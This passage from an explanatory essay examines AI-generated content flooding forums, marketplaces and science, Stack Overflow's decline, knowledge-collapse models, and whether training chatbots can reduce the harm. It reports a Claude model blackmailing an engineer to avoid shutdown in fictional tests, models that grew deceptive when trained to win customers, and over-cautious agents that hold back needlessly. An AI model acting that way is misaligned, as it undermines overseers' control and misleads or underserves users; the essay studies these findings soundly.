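This comparison probably exaggerates the buyers' reluctance. The uploads are all new, but the sales come from a catalogue of more than two million models, most of them older. CGTrader says that supply grew by 18.5% over the year. If that refers to the number of models on sale, and a sixth of the new ones were AI-made, then at the end of the year

AI share of the catalogue = (0.185 × 1/6) / 1.185 = 2.6%,

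which is the same as their share of sales. Buyers may therefore have chosen AI models about as often as other models, but at less than half the average price.

Demand grew by 5.1% that year, but average prices fell by 9.7%. If demand means the number of models sold, total revenue fell by about 5%, and the average model on sale earned about a fifth less than before. CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) describes similar complaints from artists on CGTrader and its rival Turbosquid. But supply would have grown by about 15% without the AI uploads, so AI can't explain most of the growth unless many designers used it without saying so. CGTrader also has an interest in telling its designers that human work still pays.

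Results from other markets are mixed. According to Rogelberg, the business professor Dennis Zhang estimates that coding agents had raised the number of new smartphone apps by about 160% by April 2026. The number of apps with more than ten reviews fell, which suggests that people ignored many of the new ones, though Zhang does not claim to have shown cause and effect. In a 2025 Stanford study, however, people who could choose between human and AI-generated art tended to prefer the AI-generated pieces, so buyers' choices don't reliably filter out AI work.

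AI also helps people who find writing difficult. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They used changes in the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author had begun writing with AI. After that point, authors posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, than similar authors who had not begun using AI. Among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write English as a second language, the increase was between 43% and 89%, depending on the site. Some of the increase may come from ambitious authors who would have posted more anyway. Still, a rule that treated all AI-assisted text as pollution would count it as damage when a good result reached other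 scientists because a chatbot had fixed the English.

### The published defence of slop

Kommers, Duede and colleagues argue in *Why Slop Matters* (2026) that slop can be valuable. Part of their case is economic. Many people would enjoy something too specific to earn back the cost of making it, and somebody can make it if that cost falls to almost nothing. They acknowledge that the same low cost helps dictators produce propaganda and employees produce reports nobody needs.

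The other part is about taste. Kommers and colleagues think that critics of slop may be repeating a mistake the critic Clement Greenberg made in 1939, when he dismissed popular songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, a mechanical imitation of real culture. Americans now call many of those songs classics, and Rockwell has his own museum.

Nishal and colleagues reply that critics were wrong about some low culture but not all of it, and that the same argument would also justify spam. They argue that people came to value kitsch because they shared it, argued about it and measured it against recognisable standards. They say fan fiction earned respect this way, through writers who share conventions and give one another feedback. A video made for one viewer has no such community. They also question the demand, since platforms design their feeds to make people want more content.

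For shared sites, the economic argument matters more than the one about taste. Suppose forty people would like an article about a closed branch railway, but nobody will give up a weekend to write it. An accurate AI-written article would benefit them, but the editor who has to check it may not be one of the forty. Neither side supplies the facts needed to judge whether such gains outweigh the drawbacks. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, notes that researchers are still exploring slop's broader social consequences.

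### How common AI-written text is

Researchers estimate how much text is AI-written in two main ways. One is to run a detector, which is software that classifies each text separately. The other is a vocabulary study, which estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection from how often it contains words that language models overuse, such as "crucial".

The search-marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of the web for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. By that measure, AI-generated articles overtook human ones in November 2024, and their share then levelled off. People must have written nearly all the articles from before ChatGPT's release, but the detector flagged about 4% of them. Graphite also found that 86%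 of the articles ranked in Google's search results were human-written, which supports the sceptics' view that readers see much less AI text than people publish.

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written depend heavily on whether partly AI-written pages count. The software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new web pages for *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025). Its detector attributed at least some of the text to AI on about three-quarters of the pages, but all of the text on only 2.5%. A detector can't show whether a person checked the text.

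AI-written reviews seem to be rarer, at least on large shopping sites. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, examined nearly 30,000 Amazon reviews of 500 best-selling products in 2025 and classed about 3% as AI-generated. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human reviews. Most carried Amazon's "verified purchase" mark, so many may have come from real customers, although a seller can also pay people to buy a product and praise it. If 3% of the reviews at both cafés in the earlier example were generic, the visible gap between the cafés would shrink only slightly, from 1.00 to 0.97 stars. However, some products may have a much higher share of AI-written reviews than the average for best-sellers.

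AI-written text is more common in science. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They estimated that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had passed through a language model, because words that language models often use suddenly appeared in many more abstracts. The pandemic had changed scientists' vocabulary much less. The estimate includes abstracts in which a model only polished a sentence as well as those it wrote entirely.

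Peer reviewers use AI too. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. Pangram later classed 21% of about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, another AI conference, as fully AI-generated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of reviews. AI researchers also probably use chatbots more than most scientists do.

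Averages can also hide differences between neighbouring sites. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) searched 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites for 56 words that language models overuse. By mid-2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. To test whether any set of words might have risen that much, Liu drew up 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies. The largest rise in any list was about 7%.

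Nearly all of the increase came from some of the sites. On the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, the telltale words rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words. On the most edited third, they did not rise. Liu found the same pattern in answers that nobody had edited, so the difference was not just due to editors removing the words. The pattern followed how often authors revised their own answers, not how often others corrected them. People who care enough to revise an answer may be less inclined to paste one from a chatbot, but Liu had no data on who used one and could not test this.

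### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum, has one of the best-documented declines of any shared site. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) found that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But posts had already been falling for years, from about 110,000 a week in 2016, so ChatGPT can't account for the whole decline.

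To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. They chose two mathematics forums because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They also chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

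Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the comparison sites to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that those sites had lost 11% of their posts over the same six months. Without ChatGPT, we would then expect Stack Overflow to fall from 60,000 posts a week to 53,400, and the actual figure of 40,000 is 25% below that. The real calculation also allows for each site's long-term trend and for weeks that were quiet everywhere. It gave an average loss of about 16% over the whole period, which grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023. The researchers later published a journal version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024).

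The comparison sites were also somewhat affected, because some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through VPNs. The true effect may therefore be larger than the estimate. But Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers five days after ChatGPT's release, so some of the missing posts may be answers that the ban deterred. Questions alone fell by about 12% on average, though this result was less statistically certain. Posts received about as many votes as before, which suggests that the forum was losing good posts as well as poor ones.

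The decline has since gone much further. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | not given |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | part year |

The July 2026 figure is 99.3% below the peak of 207,204 questions in March 2014. The counts exclude deleted questions and people who only read old answers. They also lack comparison sites, so they can't show how much of the later fall chatbots caused. Hostile moderation is another possible cause, but users had long complained of it and the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, so chatbots look like the main cause.

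The kinds of questions that disappeared fit this explanation. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of Python programming questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined most on topics that Stack Overflow already covered well, where a chatbot had plenty of material to learn from. Han and colleagues add that social sites such as Reddit have not seen a comparable decline.

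They conclude that difficult knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the same shares applied to the whole site, it would have received about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and fewer than 60,000 in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an earlier sign of renewal. In research on questions up to 2023, those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. The whole site received fewer than 1,672 questions in July 2026, so that increase has not lasted.

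All these figures measure people leaving to ask a chatbot, which is a different harm from flooding and shortens the queue instead of lengthening it. If the hypothetical wiki's submissions fell as steeply as Stack Overflow's questions did between 2022 and 2025, its 75 drafts a day would become six. The editors would have no backlog, but the wiki would get hardly any new material.

The people who leave may be better off, since a chatbot answers in seconds and doesn't scold beginners, but the answers they get are no longer public. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the same reasoning may continue in private chats and company wikis. If so, the knowledge has moved rather than vanished, and programmers as a group may not know less. But a student searching the web still can't find an answer that exists only in someone else's chat history.

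### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar predict in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) that losses like these could spread far beyond one forum. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. When people work on their own problems, they learn about the case and also add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution does both. If AI gives good advice about the particular case, people lose much of their reason to make the effort, and without that effort they no longer add to general knowledge.

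In the mathematical model, *X* measures how precisely a community knows the general facts, and *e* is each person's effort. General knowledge also goes out of date at a rate *d*, because the world changes. Then

1 / (next period's *X*) = *d* + 1 / (*X* + *k* × *e*),

where *k* reflects how many people share what they learn and how much their effort teaches others. Suppose that *d* is 0.1, *X* is 5 and the community's combined contribution, *k* × *e*, is also 5. Next period's *X* is again 5, so learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI then halves the contribution, *X* drops to about 4.3 in the next period and eventually settles near 3.9, provided people make no further cuts in effort.

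But they cut back further, because the model assumes that effort pays less when general knowledge is poor. Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to changes in the reward for effort. The cost of effort is proportional to effort raised to a power α. Doubling one's effort multiplies its cost by 4 when α = 2 but only by 2.3 when α = 1.2, so people adjust their effort far more at the lower value.

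Acemoglu and colleagues show that a community with almost no general knowledge recovers if α is above 1.25 and stays trapped if it is below. If *X* is already tiny and falls by another factor of 100, the effort needed to keep it at the new level falls by a factor of 10,000. With α = 2, actual effort falls only tenfold, so the remaining effort is more than enough for recovery. With α = 1.2, actual effort falls by a factor of 100,000, so knowledge keeps falling. When α is below 1.25, a community that starts with plenty of knowledge can still sustain it while AI advice is only moderately accurate. Once the advice becomes accurate enough, every community in the model eventually collapses.

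Better AI advice can therefore help each person today and leave everyone worse off later. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the policy that follows from the model is a moratorium on AI agents until public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. In the model, better sharing of human knowledge always helps, which is a more practical argument for supporting forums and wikis.

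The collapse depends on strong assumptions, including that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge and, in the basic version of the model, that AI contributes no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added a great deal to what biologists know. AI could also help a programmer turn a private fix into public documentation, so that each hour of human effort teaches more people. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI-generated data, they find that some general knowledge always survives, but their other results remain similar if such data can't fully replace human effort.

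Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine gives good answers. Hobbyists on a forum have fewer such reasons. People may stop asking in public very quickly, as Stack Overflow shows, but that doesn't mean they have stopped learning.

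Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the assumption that everyone is alike. Real communities include older experts who teach and preserve knowledge for its own sake, as grandmothers do in families. They would continue to contribute even if novices made no effort, so knowledge could not fall to zero. This is a good reply to the prediction of total collapse, but it is less reassuring for a forum, where experts mostly answer other people's questions and have little to do once those stop.

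### Model collapse and collective welfare

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, predict a loss for a different reason. Model collapse can occur when developers train a model on the output of earlier models. Unusual material disappears first, and the new model's output becomes less varied and less accurate. A person who uses AI benefits immediately but slightly worsens the AI that everyone will use later.

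In the model, people work in pairs and share the result equally. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. Suppose human work is worth 10 and takes effort valued at 4, while AI work takes effort valued at 2. AI work is also worth 10 at first, but its value falls by 0.8 for every tenth of the population that uses AI. If everybody works by hand, each person ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. The first person to use AI gets 10 − 2 = 8, so others follow.

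People stop switching to AI when half the population uses it, because AI work is then worth 6 and switching no longer benefits them. The average result is worth 8 and the average cost is 3, which leaves each person with 5, one less than before AI existed. A little AI use would have helped, since the average would be slightly more than 6 if only an eighth of the population used it. But each person counts only their own share of the damage, so use grows far beyond that level.

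Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always reduces welfare if people would have done the work anyway and quality falls steeply enough for some of them to keep working by hand. This holds whether or not quality falls linearly. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings, AI increases welfare even if its quality declines. By the same reasoning, a wiki might gain from AI-written articles on neglected subjects but lose from them on subjects that already attract good writers.

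The proof is sound, but whether it applies to the real world depends on how fast quality falls as AI use grows. Baumann and colleagues assume this rate and do not measure it. Models have kept improving since 2022 even though AI-written text has spread across the web. Developers can filter their training data, and Baumann and colleagues recommend detecting and labelling AI text for this purpose. They also assume that AI work is never better than human work, which is already false for many tasks. Their prediction is most plausible for writing that depends on recent human experience, such as reviews of a café that opened last week.

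### Extra work and lower quality

Most of the evidence on moderators' workload comes from their own accounts. When Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, its moderators explained that the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. For *"There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing"*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators, who worried about poor content, damage to social relations and the difficulty of enforcing rules. Noroozian and colleagues expect the strain to be worst in small communities, such as minority-language encyclopedias, which have few people to check facts. Software maintainers, including those of curl and Linux, describe similar problems.

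These accounts are good evidence that the burden is real, since moderators know their own work, but they don't show how large it is. Researchers and reporters tend to approach communities that have a problem, and a moderator who says the work has become exhausting may mean two extra hours a week or twenty. A rough estimate from the figures for scientific papers is that referees receive about 17% more papers if half of all authors use AI, each of them writes a third more papers, and they submit them all to journals. This estimate is calculated from the number of papers written and doesn't measure the hours referees spend.

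Evidence of lower quality is also incomplete. Votes on Stack Overflow stayed steady, which suggests that the remaining posts were about as good as before, but users may vote for an answer because it sounds good. In an experiment Liu cites, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to accepted human ones about a third of the time, usually for their style, although the answers they preferred were often wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the experiment is a better guide to how people judge answers than to how accurate AI is today.

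Kusumegi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that complex writing has become a less reliable sign of good research. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a journal or at a conference if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. An editor who still judges research by the complexity of its prose will therefore be misled more often. Publication is only a rough measure of quality, though, and the finding doesn't show that science as a whole has got worse.

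The share of text written by AI is the easiest of these effects to measure, because anyone can download millions of texts and run a detector on them. Volunteers rarely record how long they spend checking text, so outsiders can't tell a site that copes easily from one whose editors are close to quitting. Sceptics are right that a high share of AI-written text doesn't prove damage, but they can't conclude that the damage is small just because nobody recorded the hours. A community that waits for proof may not get it until its editors leave.

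## What can training achieve?

Suppose 1,000 people each paste a few notes about a café into a chatbot and ask for a short review. Of these, 950 are customers and 50 work for a business that sells reviews in bulk. If all the requests look alike, the model can't tell which come from customers, so it has to write every review or refuse every one.

Refusing prevents 50 bulk reviews but also loses 950 honest ones. If an honest review does an amount of good *g* and a bulk review does an amount of harm *h*, refusing everyone pays only if

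50 × *h* > 950 × *g*, which means *h* > 19 × *g*.

Refusing would be better only if each bulk review did more than 19 times as much harm as an honest review does good. A fake review may well mislead readers more than an honest one informs them, but hardly 19 times more, so the model should write all 1,000 reviews. Anthropic wants Claude to think about everyone who might send a request, and here that favours helping.

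Whether refusing does more good than harm depends on the mix of senders. If half of the 1,000 worked for the seller, refusing would be better if a bulk review did more harm than an honest one did good. One conversation doesn't show that proportion, but the model's developer could estimate it from account monitoring and train the model accordingly.

### Clues in a single request

Some of the seller's requests will probably look different. Suppose that 20 of the 50 ask for 200 variants of a review, and another 15 ask the model to invent a visit that never happened. A few customers do these things too. Two want 200 variants to test a spam filter at work, and five have forgotten what they ate and ask the model to make something up. The sum now comes out differently for each kind of request:

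| Request | Customers | Seller's requests | Refusing pays if *h* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 variants | 2 | 20 | 0.0005 × *g* |
| An invented visit | 5 | 15 | 0.33 × *g* |
| One review from plausible notes | 943 | 15 | 63 × *g* |

The first figure is tiny because each refusal stops 200 reviews. A model should decline those requests unless the user gives a good reason, and it should probably decline to invent visits. For people with plausible notes, the figure has instead risen from 19 to 63. Once the model has picked out the obvious cases, there is even less reason to suspect anyone else.

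Declining the seller's 20 requests for variants would prevent 4,000 reviews, leaving only the 30 requested one at a time. But the seller can respond with a short program that opens 4,000 conversations and pastes a different set of made-up notes into each. If the seller disguises the other 30 requests as well, the model receives 4,030 plausible requests from the seller and about 950 from customers. Refusing everyone would then be better than helping everyone if a bulk review did even a quarter as much harm as an honest one does good. The model can't detect the change because each conversation looks like an ordinary customer's. The provider might detect it if the seller's accounts share a payment card or a template.

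A model cannot tell some honest requests for reviews from dishonest ones, even when nobody is running a scheme. For example, a café owner's cousin who has never been there can give the model the same notes as a regular customer and make up a meal if the model asks about one.

Published examples of models handling fake reviews are easier than these. In one from *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, a user asks for 20 fake positive and 20 fake negative reviews for a shop. The model reasons that fake reviews "can undermine trust", declines, and offers to help promote the shop honestly. This case is easier because the user said outright that the reviews would be fake and asked for a suspicious number of them. A single example also doesn't show how often models refuse such requests.

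For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), researchers prompted a language model to write product reviews that seemed as human as possible. They told it to use slang, hint at memories of using the product, and include an average of five mistakes in every ten reviews. Neither people nor software could distinguish the results from real reviews. Honest customers rarely ask for spelling mistakes, so a developer could train a model to treat that instruction as a sign that the reviews may be fake. But these requests came from people studying fake reviews, and refusing them would have blocked useful research.

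### Five fishers and a lake

A model that could recognise a flood would also have to be disposed to hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this using a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model play people who share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately chooses its catch, then all of them see what the others took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses for good.

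From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If each agent takes 12 instead, they catch 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. They take another 60 in the second month, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 again and empty the lake. An extra two tons each is enough to ruin the lake, much as a few extra drafts a day can start a backlog on the hypothetical wiki.

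Piatti and colleagues also tested versions with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, which follow the same arithmetic. They ran each version five times per model. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in eight of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource within a month or two. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

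Piatti and colleagues then tried universalization, the "what if everybody did it?" reasoning that Levine and colleagues had studied in people. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. Efficiency, the group's total catch as a share of the most it could have taken sustainably, rose by 24 percentage points.

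The added sentence gave the agents both a moral question and the number they needed to answer it, a threshold that the simulation recalculated from the current stock. The experiment compared agents that had the whole sentence with agents that had none of it, so it can't show which part helped.

Nobody can give a comparable number to a model that writes café reviews, because the model has no information about how many generic reviews the café already has or how many other people are asking for one today. There may not be a threshold, since the visible difference between two cafés shrinks steadily as the share of generic reviews grows. The wiki does have a threshold, but the model has no access to the editors' queue.

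Even if the model were given the wiki's limit, it would have trouble keeping to it. It can't partly fill a request for a draft, the way a fisher can take 10 tons instead of 12. If 35 people ask for drafts and the editors can handle only 20, the model has to refuse 15 people whose requests are no worse than the rest.

### Newer models and the missing number

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version, which Piatti and colleagues had found easier for models than the other two. They ran each model three times with the extra sentence and three times without it. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months without the sentence. Several weaker models lasted that long only with it:

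| Model | Months without the sentence | Months with it | Catch per agent without it | Catch per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 33 tons | 20 tons |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 tons | 66 tons |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 tons | 89 tons |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 tons | 120 tons |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 tons | 116 tons |

Without the extra sentence, GPT-4o kept the lake's fish from running out, but only by catching far less than the sustainable maximum of 120 tons per agent. Adding the sentence made it less cautious. A chatbot that holds back to protect a wiki could also be too cautious and turn people away when the editors have nothing to do.

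Much of the improvement seems to come from better reasoning about the resource. When Piatti and colleagues tested the models' skills separately, those that could calculate the threshold tended to sustain the resource for longer. Today's models could probably work out the lake's threshold, because the instructions state how fast the fish multiply and how many people are fishing. But a model asked for a café review can't calculate how many other people are asking for one, however good its arithmetic is.

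The agents also depended on talking to one another. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch in isolation, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. In the full simulation, agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more. Copies of a chatbot that help different customers normally can't communicate with each other either.

The way a task is described also affects how models behave. Curvo and colleagues wrote another version, with the same mathematics as the lake game, in which housemates have to clear away rubbish before it makes the house unliveable. Nearly all the models succeeded, including Llama-2-13B, which had ruined the lake in the first month. A developer who wants a model to show restraint with wiki drafts would therefore have to test it on wiki drafts, because good behaviour in a fishing game is weak evidence of how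 it would handle them.

### How far a trained habit carries

In GovSim, the reminder to think about everybody was part of the prompt. A developer who wants a model to have this habit wherever people use it has to train the model to have it, but training on one kind of case doesn't always change how a model behaves in others.

Anthropic met this problem when Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies. Before these remedies, the model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the model in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought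 it down to about 1%.

A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19%.

Training on cases like the test improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits, whereas the model trained on advice did better in those too. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on 10,000 requests for café reviews might get one that handles those requests well but still pads bug reports. The developer could instead write examples in which a user asks for advice about a shared resource, such as whether to submit ten wiki drafts they haven't read. The model's answers would explain who has to check the drafts and what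 else those people could do with the time. This might carry over to forums and software projects, but the developer would have to test it on kinds of text that were missing from the training.

Habits that a model learns in conversation may also fail when it acts as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour largely to this problem. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, which did not prepare the model for situations where it could use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats helped, even though the model never needed those tools. So a developer who teaches a chatbot to ask whether someone has read the sources can't assume that an agent will do the same before submitting a draft on its own.

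Examples can also teach the wrong lesson. A model trained on examples of declining to write 200 café reviews might learn to distrust any request for a large number of texts, rather than to protect readers. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models read synthetic documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. Documents that explain the reason for the refusal should therefore make the model more likely to learn to protect readers.

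Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But they tested this with rewards for harmless behaviour, and they don't claim their methods would hold up if the rewards encouraged bad behaviour. That could easily happen with reviews. If graders prefer a chatbot that writes the review at once, rewards for pleasing them will discourage it from asking questions first.

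In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A developer may therefore find it harder to check whether a model that refused a request for 200 reviews did so to protect readers or because of the number.

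Lindsey's view is compatible with the success of the advice examples, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training fails. But it is easier to teach a model about blackmail than about aggregate harm. A model that understands why blackmail is wrong can recognise it from the situation in front of it, whereas understanding why floods of text do damage isn't enough for it to judge whether the next draft is part of one.

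### When another model will write it

A well-trained model can reduce a flood only to the extent that its users were causing it and don't get the text elsewhere. This gives a simple formula:

fall in the total = share of the flood from this model × fraction declined × (1 − substitution).

Substitution is the proportion of users refused by a model who get an equivalent text from another model or write it some other way. Suppose a model produces 40% of the flood, training makes it refuse to write half of that, and 80% of the users it refuses still get an equivalent text. The total falls by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

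On the hypothetical wiki, a 4% cut in the 35 daily chatbot drafts would remove 1.4 drafts, so the backlog would grow by 13.6 a day instead of 15. To stop the growth, chatbot drafts would have to fall by 15 a day, or 43%. A company whose model writes 40% of the chatbot drafts can't achieve that alone, even if the model declines every request for one and no users switch to another model.

Tests with other kinds of undesirable text suggest that people who want to switch have somewhere to go:

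- *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write arguments that rely on fallacies. Two of them, a Claude model and GPT-5.5, refused most requests. The other two almost never refused.
- Modi (2026) asked six consumer chatbots for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses.
- Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from honest curiosity to blatant academic fraud. The Claude models were the most resistant to repeated requests, but people could use every model for fraud or junk science.

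The academic fraud test comes closest to flooding, because junk papers also take up referees' time. All three tests measured how often models complied, but none tracked what people did after a refusal, so the 80% in the example remains a guess.

*DeflectBench* also found that about a quarter of Claude's outputs fell between refusing and complying, because they included disclaimers that undercut the argument. The disclaimers may help a reader who sees the whole answer, but someone selling café reviews would delete them before posting.

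Curvo and colleagues mixed different models in a simulated fishing group to test how much damage a careless minority can do. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the lake's fish stock for 12 months in every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group succeeded in about a third of the runs. With two and three, the stock collapsed in the first month. A careful majority did not guarantee success, since four GPT-4 Turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

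The careful agents could persuade the careless ones to take less, and could make up for the excess by taking less themselves. A chatbot can do neither, and a model that declines to write bad reviews can't make up for those that another model has already written.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes, because their makers publish the parameters and anyone can run or alter them. A seller whom every large AI company has banned can download one and generate reviews on a rented computer, where no model provider can monitor the activity. The seller doesn't need the newest model, because older ones already write convincing café reviews.

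The makers of open-weight models can train in the same habits as other developers, and many people who download a model will use it unchanged, but others can train the habits out. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives an idea of how little work retraining takes, though its experiment did not aim to remove safeguards. El and Zou altered the behaviour of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a single pass through training data built from 1,024 product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles. Their method adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

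Training can therefore have only a limited effect on professional sellers, because they can switch to other models. Even if every company's model declined every bulk request, sellers could still use the open-weight models already on people's computers, which nobody can recall.

### Commercial pressure

El and Zou tested whether training a model to win customers makes it less honest. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each read two competing messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the simulated audience thought of each message.

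The researchers checked for five kinds of bad behaviour in each of the two models. In nine of these ten cases, the behaviour became more common after training, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

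The relative increases sound more alarming than the underlying rates. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% of pitches to as much as 1.43%, which is a 57% increase but about five more pitches in every thousand. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%.

It is also unclear how much the dishonesty helped. The version of Qwen with the most misrepresentation won only 50.08% of its sales contests against the original, which is practically a tie. This result doesn't fit the bargain El and Zou describe, in which companies gain customers by giving up alignment.

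El and Zou measured false or harmful statements, whereas the texts that flood a forum may all be true. Their experiment still bears on flooding because it shows that training for one thing can weaken another habit as a side effect. A company that trains its chatbot on users' choices may find that they prefer the version that writes a café review immediately. If it keeps rewarding that version, the chatbot will gradually stop asking users what they ate, without anyone at the company deciding to drop the question.

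If a shop's software generated a million pitches, even an increase of about half a percentage point in the share that are misleading would add about 5,200 misleading pitches. El and Zou conclude that preventing a "race to the bottom" will take stronger governance and incentives that make companies bear the social costs. Two small models and a simulated audience are too little evidence for that conclusion, but the pressure they describe also exists in other industries.

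### Users who don't go looking

The best reply to these doubts is that most people aren't determined to get around a chatbot's training. The 35 people who send chatbot drafts to the wiki each day mean to help, and they use whichever chatbot is already open. If it asks whether they have read the sources, some will read them and others will decide not to send a draft. Few will install an open-weight model to avoid the question. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training can deter casual misuse.

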